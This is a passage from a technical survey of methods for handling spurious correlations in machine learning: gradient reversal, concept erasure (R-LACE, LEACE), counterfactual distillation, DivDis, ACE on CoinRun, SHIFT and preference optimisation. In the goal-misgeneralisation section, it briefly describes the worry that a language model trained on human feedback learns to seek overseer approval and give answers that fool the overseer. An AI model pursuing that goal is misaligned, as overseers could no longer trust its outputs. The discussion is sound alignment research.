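
The adversary can also raise the loss without finding a shortcut, and each restraint meant to prevent this assumes something about the groups. ARL assumes that a simple function of the features and the class can describe the groups, and DebiAN favours groups of equal size. AGRO starts from clusters, so it depends on the minority examples having similar features. None of these restraints identifies the core features. The adversary has the same inputs and classes as the methods that use fixed rules, so the theorem of Lin and colleagues also applies to it.

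It is unclear how widely researchers still use learned adversaries of this kind. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) continues worst-case training with new ambiguity sets, the sets of distributions over which a method takes the worst case. It cites AGRO as related work for handling multiple spurious features. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also reweights examples without group labels, but bases the weights on the model's own uncertainty. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need group labels. Kumar's blur test and the classification tree of Garg and colleagues, both from 2026, find minority examples without an adversary. These few examples don't establish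 that researchers have abandoned learned adversaries.

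## Adversaries that act on representations or inputs

The adversaries in Group DRO, ARL and AGRO change how much each training example counts. Other adversaries change what the classifier receives, either by removing information from a network's features or by altering the images. Those that act on features usually need the spurious feature's value for every training example, so an adversarial method can still require labels.

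### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal divides a network into an encoder *g*, which computes features, and a classifier *h*. It adds an adversary *a*, which tries to predict an attribute *z*, such as the background of a photograph or a person's gender, from the same features:

$$\min_{g,h}\ \max_{a}\ L_{\mathrm{task}}\big(h(g(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L_{\mathrm{attr}}\big(a(g(x)),z\big)$$

The adversary lowers its own loss *L*_attr while the encoder raises it, and λ sets the balance with the main task. In practice, a layer between the encoder and the adversary reverses the sign of the gradient, so a single backward pass trains all three parts. The encoder's parameters change by

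$$\theta_g\leftarrow\theta_g-\eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{task}}}{\partial\theta_g}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{attr}}}{\partial\theta_g}\right)$$

If a parameter has a gradient of 0.3 for the task loss and 0.5 for the adversary's loss on the attribute, and λ is 1, the update slightly increases the task loss because it increases the adversary's loss more.

The adversary's loss compares its prediction with the true attribute, so every training example needs an attribute label, which is effectively the same requirement as Group DRO's. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) identifies this requirement as a limitation of earlier adversarial methods for language models.

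Even with labels for the attribute, adversarial training may not remove it. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg found that a new classifier could often still recover the attribute from text features after adversarial training appeared to converge. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) recount this finding in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* and report a more extreme case. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies while an adversary tried to predict gender. The adversary's accuracy was close to chance by the end of training, but new classifiers recovered gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with 96.9% without an adversary. The gap between how often the model correctly identified men's and women's professions did not shrink either.

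One reason this can happen is that the encoder only has to defeat the adversary it trains against. Suppose a feature is +1 for men and −1 for women, and the adversary has learned this code. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong every time, but a new classifier can learn the swapped code and predict gender perfectly. This is another form of the cycling that can affect any minimax problem.

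### Replacing the attribute labels

MABR, short for multilayer adversarial bias removal, keeps gradient reversal but infers the labels:

1. Train the main model for one epoch. At each layer of its encoder, train a detector to predict from that layer's features whether the main model will classify an example correctly. The detector doesn't receive the class label.
2. Flag the examples that a detector confidently expects the model to get right, together with those the model gets wrong.
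3. Train a discriminator at each layer to separate flagged from unflagged examples, and reverse its gradient in the encoder.

The reasoning is that if a detector can predict success without knowing the task, the example probably contains a simple cue. Yin and colleagues tested MABR on predicting sentiment in tweets, with race inferred from dialect as the attribute, and profession in biographies, with gender as the attribute. They chose the stopping epoch without attribute labels, by allowing accuracy to fall to 98% of its maximum. The gap in the table is the root-mean-square difference in true positive rate (the share of a class that the model recognises) between two demographic groups. All results are for BERT.

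| Method | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: gap | Profession: accuracy | Profession: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1% | 0.243 | 86.9% | 0.135 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.2% | 0.191 | 84.9% | 0.132 |
| Just Train Twice's error set with gradient reversal | 76.8% | 0.173 | 85.5% | 0.129 |
| MABR's flags with extra weight | 76.6% | 0.168 | 85.6% | 0.131 |
| MABR | 76.6% | 0.137 | 85.7% | 0.101 |

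Gradient reversal did slightly better than giving the errors extra weight when both used the same error set. Combining gradient reversal with MABR's own flags produced a larger improvement.

It's less clear that the flags would identify a spurious feature in Waterbirds. A model that relied on the background would classify most majority images easily and misclassify the counterexamples, so MABR could flag both. The discriminator would then learn little about the background. Not flagging the misclassified examples avoids this problem, and increased the gap only from 0.137 to 0.139 on sentiment and from 0.101 to 0.119 on professions.

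### Linear erasure by a game or by a formula

Other methods leave the trained network alone and edit its features afterwards. Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (R-LACE), the method that Ravfogel and colleagues propose, sets a linear predictor with weights θ against a projection *P*, which deletes a chosen number of directions from the feature vectors *x*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{n}\ell\big(z_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

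The predictor is trained to recover the attribute *z*, and the projection is trained to prevent this. Projections don't form a convex set, so Ravfogel and colleagues also allow weighted averages of them, which makes the problem better behaved. The algorithm alternates a gradient step for θ with one for *P*, then moves *P* back into the permitted set.

Removing one direction from the features of a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned lowered the accuracy of linear gender prediction from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the level of always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. An earlier method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a gender classifier and deletes the direction it uses. It had to remove about 100 directions to get a similar drop in gender prediction, and accuracy on professions fell to 71.9%.

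Least-squares concept erasure, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), replaces the game with a formula. It rests on a theorem: a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average feature vector is the same for every value of the attribute. It is therefore enough to remove the covariance between the features and the attribute:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[x]\big)$$

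Here *W* rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The projection *P* picks out the part that varies with the attribute, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. This edit changes the features the least on average of all the linear edits that meet the condition.

| | R-LACE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Alternating gradient steps | One formula based on averages and covariances |
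| Guarantee | Exact for linear regression and some related losses, approximate for classification | No linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss |
| Attribute labels | Needed to fit the edit, not to apply it | Needed to fit the edit, not to apply it |
| Reported speed | Baseline | Around 100 times faster |

The speed comparison comes from *LEACE* and covers only the erasure step. Applying the formula at every layer of a large language model also requires either storing the intermediate features, which took up to 500 gigabytes, or recomputing them, which makes the computation grow with the square of the number of layers.

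### What the guarantee leaves out

A simplified version of Waterbirds shows how much information linear erasure can leave. It uses the bird and background features from the last-layer retraining example, *z_c* and *z_s*, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The classes are equally common and the two features match in 95% of images. Their covariance is then 0.9, and applying the formula to the background leaves a single feature:

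$$z_c-0.9\,z_s$$

The feature's value is 0.1 for a waterbird on water, 1.9 for a waterbird on land, −0.1 for a landbird on land and −1.9 for a landbird on water. Its average over images with water is 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1.9 = 0, and its average over images with land is also 0, so the guarantee holds. But the feature's sign still identifies the bird in every image, so it also correctly indicates the background in 95% of them.

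This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, and accuracy isn't a convex loss. Similarly, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples by the attribute when the averages are equal. In the example, a random image with water scores higher than a random image with land 90% of the time.

Erasure has also damaged the core feature. Majority images now lie only 0.1 from the boundary, so a little noise could put them on the wrong side. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses a later method, SPLINCE, which is meant to limit this damage by preserving the covariance between the features and the class label.

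Nonlinear predictors can recover still more of the erased information. After R-LACE removed gender from a set of word vectors, a small neural network predicted it with over 90% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend passing the edited features only to a linear classifier, such as a network's last layer. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes preventing recovery by nonlinear predictors as a largely open problem.

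Even a linear classifier can remain biased after LEACE. On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy on professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier to the edited features raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average features of men and women overall, but their averages within a profession can still differ.

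### Why removing a feature can lower accuracy

Reweighting balances the groups, which removes the spurious feature's correlation with the class but leaves the classifier free to use the feature. Erasure removes the feature itself, along with any useful information it contains. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) examines the consequences.

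They study linear regression with fewer training examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and the model takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. In their simplest example, the target *y* and the spurious feature *s* both depend on two core features:

$$y=2z_1+2z_2,\qquad s=z_1+\alpha z_2$$

The only training example has *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 0, *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Without *s*, the model gives *z*₁ a weight of 2 and *z*₂ a weight of 0. With *s*, it gives *z*₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. Since *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, the model's prediction is then 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂. The correct weight on the core feature *z*₂ is 2, but the training data can't determine it because *z*₂ never varies there. Including the spurious feature *s* gives *z*₂ a weight of α instead of 0, which reduces the error whenever α is between 0 and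 4.

Even when the data are balanced, removing the spurious feature may or may not help. Another example from Khani and Liang has four core features, with *y* = *z*₁ + *z*₃ and *s* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ − *z*₄. In both training examples *s* is 1, while *y* is 1 in one and 0 in the other, so *s* carries no information about *y*. The model without *s* learns to predict *z*₁, and the model with *s* predicts (2*z*₁ − *z*₂ + *s*)/3. The first two test examples in the table are Khani and Liang's, and the other two follow from the same equations.

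| Core features (*z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃, *z*₄) | *s* | Correct *y* | Prediction without *s* | Prediction with *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0, 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0, 0, 1, −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing *s* helps on the upper pair and hurts on the lower pair, although both pairs have the same values of *s* and *y* as the training data. Khani and Liang prove more generally that, unless *y* is a multiple of *s*, the values of *s* and *y* alone don't determine whether removing *s* will help, because the effect also depends on the core features.

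In their experiments with neural networks, losses were small on average, but changes within groups were large. One task was to detect lipstick in CelebA photographs, with earrings as the spurious feature and 1,000 labelled training examples.

| Group | Share of data | Accuracy with the earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
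| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removal succeeded by the measure used for spurious correlations, as worst-group accuracy rose by almost 26 points. The experiment was less thorough than true erasure because it withheld a separate yes-or-no input for earrings but left the earrings visible in the photographs. However, removing one spurious input can make a model rely more on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour and kept earrings, accuracy in the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

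Unlabelled data can recover most of the lost average accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a second model, without that input, on both the new and original labels. The second model's accuracy was 83.2% on average and 58.7% on the earrings-only group. The additional photographs needed earring labels but not lipstick labels.

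### Small perturbations of the input

The most common form of adversarial training makes small changes to the input. For each image *x*, an attack looks for a perturbation δ that raises the loss, using projected gradient steps:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big)$$

After each step, Π_ε limits the perturbation to a maximum size of ε. After the last step, the classifier trains on the altered image with its original label. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes, so each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

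Training a classifier against small perturbations makes it harder to fool with tiny changes to an image, but such changes can't turn a lake into a forest, so the background remains a useful clue. Moayeri and colleagues reported in 2022 that this training can even increase reliance on spurious features.

The simplified Waterbirds features show how this can happen. Compare a linear model that gives the bird a weight of 1 with one that gives the bird and the background 0.5 each. A model's margin on an image is its score in favour of the correct class. Without an attack, the average margin is 1 for the bird-only model and 0.95 for the mixed one. An attack that can move the pair of features by a distance of up to 0.5 lowers every margin by

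$$0.5\sqrt{w_c^2+w_s^2}$$

which is 0.50 for the bird-only model and 0.35 for the mixed one. The average margins become 0.50 and 0.60, so the mixed model now looks better, although its margin on counterexamples is −0.35. Spreading weight over two features makes a model less sensitive to this attack, just as it lowered the sum of squares in Khani and Liang's example.

The result depends on the type of attack. If the attack can change each feature separately by up to 0.5, both models lose 0.5 and the bird-only model stays ahead. The mixed model regains its advantage if the background feature is strong enough compared with the bird feature.

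Bias-adversarial augmentation uses adversarial attacks to create artificial counterexamples. It alters an image to fool a second model, trained to rely on the spurious feature, while trying to preserve the main model's prediction. The method needs no group labels but, like Learning from Failure, assumes that the second model relies on the spurious feature. A perturbation can also fool that model without changing anything a person would recognise as the background.

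### Learning how to mix images

Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, give the adversary much less freedom. They first split the training data into probable majority and minority examples, for instance by stopping an identifier at 85% training accuracy and treating the 15% it gets wrong as the minority. They then blend an image *x*₁ from the majority set with an image *x*₂ from the minority set, and blend their labels in the same proportions:

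$$x_{\mathrm{mix}}=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad y_{\mathrm{mix}}=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

A small network takes the features of both images as input and outputs a probability distribution from which the algorithm draws λ. Gradient reversal trains this network to raise the classifier's loss on the blended images. The adversary never predicts the spurious feature, so no one has to label it.

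The adversary controls only the proportions of the blend, so it can't erase the bird. But it can raise the loss without making the image a better counterexample. If the two images belong to different classes, the lowest loss that any classifier can achieve on the blend is

$$-\lambda\log\lambda-(1-\lambda)\log(1-\lambda)$$

This rises from 0 to 0.69 as λ approaches 0.5, so an even blend always looks difficult. Morerio and colleagues add an optional penalty that keeps the average λ close to the minority set's share of the data. If that share is 15%, a typical blend would be 85% minority image. They report higher accuracy than competing methods on benchmarks that include Waterbirds and CelebA. The method still needs some real counterexamples to blend.

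### Removing the shortcut from the image

Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, designed a method for data with no counterexamples at all. They argue that the core feature is usually still present in majority images, and that a network overlooks it because another feature is easier to use. The method trains four networks:

1. A first classifier learns the task in the ordinary way and picks up the shortcut.
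2. An encoder learns to represent everything in the image except what the first classifier uses.
3. A decoder combines the encoder's output with the first classifier's features. It reconstructs the original image and also produces an altered version that a final classifier can't recognise.
4. The final classifier trains on the original and altered images, both with the original labels.

The decoder and the final classifier are the opponents. With *C* classes, and *p_i* as the final classifier's probability for class *i*, the decoder minimises

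$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log p_i$$

which is lowest when every class is equally likely. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.30, while a prediction with 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives 4.15. The decoder could reach the minimum by producing a blank image, so additional losses require it to preserve the information in the encoder's output. Reconstructing the original with a second output also discourages it from discarding that information.

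Duboudin and colleagues built three test problems. In one, each class of handwritten digit has its own colour in training. In the other two, each image contains a small patch whose colour or position identifies the class of the object shown. These patterns hold for every training image. They report that existing methods gave unsatisfactory results and that theirs succeeded on all three problems. They also report competitive results on BAR, a set of photographs of people doing activities such as climbing and diving in typical settings.

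The three problems are easier in one respect than Waterbirds with its counterexamples removed. All the test digits have the same colour, for example, so colour is uninformative but not systematically misleading, and a classifier that has learned both colour and shape can still use shape. In the Waterbirds test set, half the backgrounds suggest the wrong bird, and nothing in the method favours the bird over the background. Duboudin and colleagues keep both features deliberately, because the one a network learns first may not be spurious.

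### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses a judge to decide which feature is core. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*:

1. For each training image, choose a different class and alter the image until the classifier predicts that class.
2. Show the original and altered images to a judge, called the teacher, who decides whether the core feature has changed.
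3. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a classifier of hair colour relies on gender. The generator may turn a blond woman into a blond man when asked to alter her image so that the classifier calls it "not blond". The teacher still labels the image "blond", and it is added to the training data as a new example of the rare group. Bender and colleagues also describe adding images in which the core feature did change, labelled with the new class, but their algorithm leaves these out.

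The alteration works like an adversarial attack, since it follows the classifier's gradient towards another prediction. To avoid imperceptible changes, the generator filters the gradient through a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images. Bender and colleagues use a version called SCE, which favours small changes and varied results. On tissue images from several hospitals, accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with SCE, but stayed at 55.3% with one older generator and fell to 48.4% with another.

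The teacher can be a person, another network (an "oracle") or a program that checks whether the changes fall inside a mask marking the core feature. A human teacher must be able to recognise the core feature but doesn't need to know the spurious one in advance. The teacher's judgement is the kind of outside information that the theorem of Lin and colleagues requires. In a test on synthetic images of squares, all three types of teacher improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

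Most of the experiments used an oracle trained on data without the spurious correlation. A developer with such data could train the classifier on it directly, so these experiments are better evidence of what good feedback can achieve than of how easy it is to get.

Bender and colleagues also use the teacher to choose the final model. They select by feedback accuracy, the share of altered validation images in which the teacher agrees that the core feature changed, rather than by validation accuracy. This avoids group labels but gives the teacher more images to judge.

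Bender and colleagues do not report the resources used per image. For 1,000 training images, their algorithm requires 1,000 generated images and 1,000 judgements per round, excluding validation. At five seconds per judgement, a person would need about 1.4 hours per round. The generator also has to run again each round because the classifier has changed. Bender and colleagues consider human feedback impractical for experiments that need thousands of judgements, which is one reason they used an oracle.

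## Training data with no counterexamples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation generates counterexamples and has a judge label them. Most other methods need the training data to contain some already. Without its 240 counterexamples, two of the four groups in Waterbirds are empty, so Group DRO and balancing have no examples to upweight. An identifier model makes no mistakes on this data whether it relies on the bird or the background, so its errors can't reveal which feature it uses. The identifiability argument applies in full, because labelling by bird and labelling by background fit the data equally well.

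A network trained on data with no counterexamples may still have learned the core feature, as Kirichenko and colleagues found, but the reason to rely on that feature has to come from outside the labelled data. Entropic adversarial augmentation keeps both the core and spurious features in use but doesn't choose between them.

### Goal misgeneralisation and CoinRun

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, study this problem as goal misgeneralisation. Their usual subject is an agent, a system that chooses actions and learns from rewards. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, define the failure with two reward functions, the intended one *R* and a substitute *R′*. If π is the agent's behaviour and π^R is the behaviour that earns the most of reward *R*, then

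$$\pi\approx\pi^{R'}\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{in training},\qquad \pi\approx\pi^{R'}\not\approx\pi^{R}\ \text{in new environments}$$

Pursuing either reward leads to the same behaviour in training. In the new environment, the agent is still competent but pursues *R′*. An agent that lost its skills would not meet this definition.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. Touching lava or a monster ends the level. In the training levels the coin is always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward every time. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

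The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that made only random rightward moves and jumps. An agent can get the coin without seeking it, because the coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end. In one level that Armstrong and colleagues watched, the trained agent had passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

In CoinRun, a designer could add counterexamples by moving the coin in some training levels. Alignment researchers worry about cases where nobody can do the equivalent. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) describes this concern for language models that learn from human feedback. If people can judge every training task correctly, "what the overseer approves of" and "what is actually good" predict the reward equally well. The counterexamples would be tasks where a bad answer fools the overseer,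 who therefore can't label them correctly.

### Keeping several hypotheses open

Ordinary training returns one model, usually the one that relies on the simplest feature. Another approach is to train several models that all fit the data but rely on different features, and choose between them later. Teney and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and colleagues summarise, train a collection of models and penalise them when their gradients point the same way. DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", uses one network with several output layers, called heads, and an extra set of unlabelled examples. With two heads, the objective has the form

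$$\min\ \ell_1+\ell_2+\lambda\,I(\hat{y}_1;\hat{y}_2)$$

The losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ make both heads fit the labelled training data. Minimising *I*, the mutual information between their predictions on the unlabelled data, pushes the heads towards different rules. A head that put every unlabelled image in the same class would also make *I* zero, so such a method also has to discourage constant predictions.

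Suppose the labelled data are Waterbirds without counterexamples, and the unlabelled images have evenly split backgrounds. If one head follows the bird and the other follows the background, their predictions on the unlabelled images are independent and *I* is zero. If both follow the background, *I* is 0.69. The penalty therefore favours having one head for each feature. But if the unlabelled images contain no counterexamples either, the bird and background heads always agree, and *I* is again 0.69 when the two backgrounds are equally common. The unlabelled data must therefore contain examples where the correlation fails, although nobody has to identify them.

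A person then labels a few images on which the heads disagree, and DivDis keeps the head that gets them right. One label is enough if both heads follow their features perfectly. If each head departs from its feature 10% of the time, one label picks the bird head with 90% probability, and a majority of three labels does so with 97%. DivDis replaces group labels with a handful of class labels and unlabelled data from a different distribution. uLA also works without group labels, but it assumes that an easily learned feature is spurious. DivDis doesn't need this assumption because it uses the person's labels to choose between the heads.

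Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The ACE agent learned in the following steps:

1. Train on the original levels, recording which situations earned a reward.
2. Explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and save images from the first 50 time steps without receiving any reward.
3. Compare these images with the training data and produce two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
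4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each candidate, and ask which shows the correct behaviour.
5. Train for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as the reward.

A "prudent" version skips step 4 and maximises the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels where it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
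|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | None | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | None | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | Unlabelled images | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE | Unlabelled images and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than four-fold improvement, because 16.20 is over four times 3.63. Compared directly with the standard agent, ACE got the coin in about a fifth more levels. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and it's hard to tell how many of those misses were due to the levels' difficulty without a score for an agent trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins. ACE also trained on the new kind of level, while the standard agent did not. That extra training was short compared with the original 200 million time steps, and ACE turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, so a better goal probably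 accounts for much of the gain. These results come from ACE's developers, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't use the published description to check how it produces its candidates.

The human's choice was also easy in CoinRun, because there were only two candidates, one was right, and a person could tell them apart from a picture. If the candidates were "give a good answer" and "give an answer that looks good", examples of each might look the same to the person choosing.

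### Switching off features by hand

Marks and colleagues look inside the model instead of at its behaviour. Their method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), has a person read a classifier's internal features and remove the irrelevant ones. Single neurons are rarely readable because they tend to respond to several unrelated things, so SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a vector **x** from inside the network as a sum of a few directions **v**_i from a large dictionary:

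$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each direction is a feature, and *f_i* measures how active it is. One feature might respond to female-associated language in biographies, for example. The constant **b** is the same for every input, and **ε** is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, between 1% and 15% of the variance in these experiments. SHIFT then has four steps:

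1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those with a large effect.
2. Have a person inspect each remaining feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, train the edited classifier further on the same data.

Testing every feature separately would be slow, so step 1 uses gradients. If the loss *m* changes at a rate of ∂*m*/∂*f_i*, switching off the feature changes it by roughly

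$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

If a feature has an activation of 3 and lowers the loss by 0.2 per unit, setting it to zero would raise the loss by an estimated 0.6. Marks and colleagues use a more accurate version of this estimate that combines gradients from ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, with a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Step 1 left 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more or less likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant.

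| Method | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
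| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing is an earlier method that classifies a text by its similarity to a list of named concepts. Because the test groups are equal in size, accuracy on the counterexamples (female professors and male nurses) equals the table's figure for profession accuracy minus its figure for agreement with gender, plus 50 points. This gives 24.5% for the original classifier, 84.5% for SHIFT and 91.1% for SHIFT with further training. The further training used the same biographies, in which gender predicts profession perfectly, but the classifier didn't start relying on gender again, presumably because the features that carried it were switched off.

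Choosing the features by hand also beat choosing them with gender labels by 13 points on the worst group. The labelled version removed the features that contributed most to predicting gender, some of which may also have helped in recognising a profession.

This method replaces group labels with human judgement about features and a large collection of ordinary text, which is used to train the autoencoders and interpret their features. The person judging the features doesn't have to know the spurious one in advance, but does have to recognise it as irrelevant. The test made this easier because the judges had designed the experiment around gender, and gendered language is easy to recognise. A spurious feature would be harder to remove if it were subtle or if the autoencoders failed to capture it.

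SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version of SHIFT. Instead of asking a person, it ranks the features by their contribution to a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the spurious attribute, and switches off the ones at the top. Its score is the share of the accuracy gap that this closes:

$$\frac{A_{\mathrm{edited}}-A_{\mathrm{biased}}}{A_{\mathrm{balanced}}-A_{\mathrm{biased}}}$$

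With the profession accuracies above, SHIFT before further training would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. But training the probe for this automated test requires labels for the spurious attribute, which SHIFT was designed to avoid. The test is reasonable for comparing autoencoders on a known bias, but it can't find an unknown one.

### A skin-lesion group absent from training

Pruning Spurious Correlations (PRUSC) has no human judge and no second dataset. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, start from the observation that a trained network tends to place images with the same spurious feature close together. PRUSC tries to break up these clusters by removing some of the network's connections:

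1. Cluster the training images by the trained network's features.
2. Select a class-balanced subset of about 10% of the images. Include every image whose class differs from the dominant class of its cluster, and draw the rest evenly across clusters.
3. Freeze the network's weights and learn which of them to keep.
4. Train the remaining network briefly on the same subset.

Step 3 minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\sum_i\pi_i+\beta L_{\mathrm{con}}$$

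where *L*_CE is the classification loss and π_i controls the chance of keeping weight *i*. The term *L*_con is a contrastive loss, which pulls together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images in the same cluster.

The researchers tested PRUSC on photographs of skin lesions like those they had used to study last-layer retraining. Again, no malignant lesion had a coloured patch, so they pasted patches onto malignant images to test the missing group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 34.4% with ERM to 75.1%, while average accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 86.1%. Deep Feature Reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7% and Group DRO 59.0%, but both trained on artificial examples of the missing group. Refitting only the last layer on PRUSC's subset gave 48.8%, so most of the gain came from the pruning and the training that followed.

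These data lack one group, but the correlation is still imperfect. Among lesions without a patch, 79% are benign and 21% malignant. A classifier can't use patches to separate those, so it has to learn something about the lesions. In Waterbirds without counterexamples, the background alone would classify every training image. The clusters might correspond to types of water or to species of bird, and PRUSC can't determine which ones it should break up.

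Even on the lesion data, the result depends on how closely the pasted patches resemble real ones. PRUSC never trained on pasted patches, so it can't have learned to associate them with malignancy. But if they look different from real patches, they may trigger the shortcut less strongly. The baseline is also much lower than the 64.4% that the same researchers reported for ERM in their earlier study, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

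PRUSC assumes that clusters reflect spurious features, and uses no group labels for training or validation. Le and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at eight and removed about half of the weights. They also compared other values by worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where these settings did well, so group labels may have indirectly influenced the choice.

### Tie training for language models

Companies often adapt language models to human preferences by training them on people's choices between two responses to a prompt. Length or flattery may predict the preferred response without making it better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the comparisons. In the paper's simplified model, each response has core and spurious features,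 and training gives each feature a weight. The margin *m* is the preferred response's weighted score minus the other's, and the loss, log(1 + e^−m), falls as *m* grows.

For small margins, the weights θ settle where

$$\Sigma\,\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The vector μ is the average difference in features between preferred and rejected responses, Σ describes how these differences vary together, and β is a setting of DPO. Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious weights are generally nonzero if the spurious features differ on average between preferred and rejected responses or correlate with the core features. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because μ and Σ stay the same.

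Their remedy is to add ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features, and to choose the "preferred" one at random. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss on a tie is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log(1+e^{-m})+\log(1+e^{m})\Big]$$

The average loss is 0.69 at *m* = 0 and 1.13 at *m* = 2 or −2, so it is lowest when the model scores the two responses equally. Since their core features are equal, the model can only do this by reducing its weights on the spurious features.

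The theorem excludes the case where a spurious feature exactly duplicates a core one, but the same equations show what ties do there. With one feature of each kind, identical in every comparison, the original data fix only the sum θ_c + θ_s. Any split between the two weights fits equally well, which is the identifiability problem again. If ties make up a share 1 − α of the data and *v* is their average squared spurious difference, subtracting one equation from the other leaves

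$$(1-\alpha)\,v\,\theta_s=0$$

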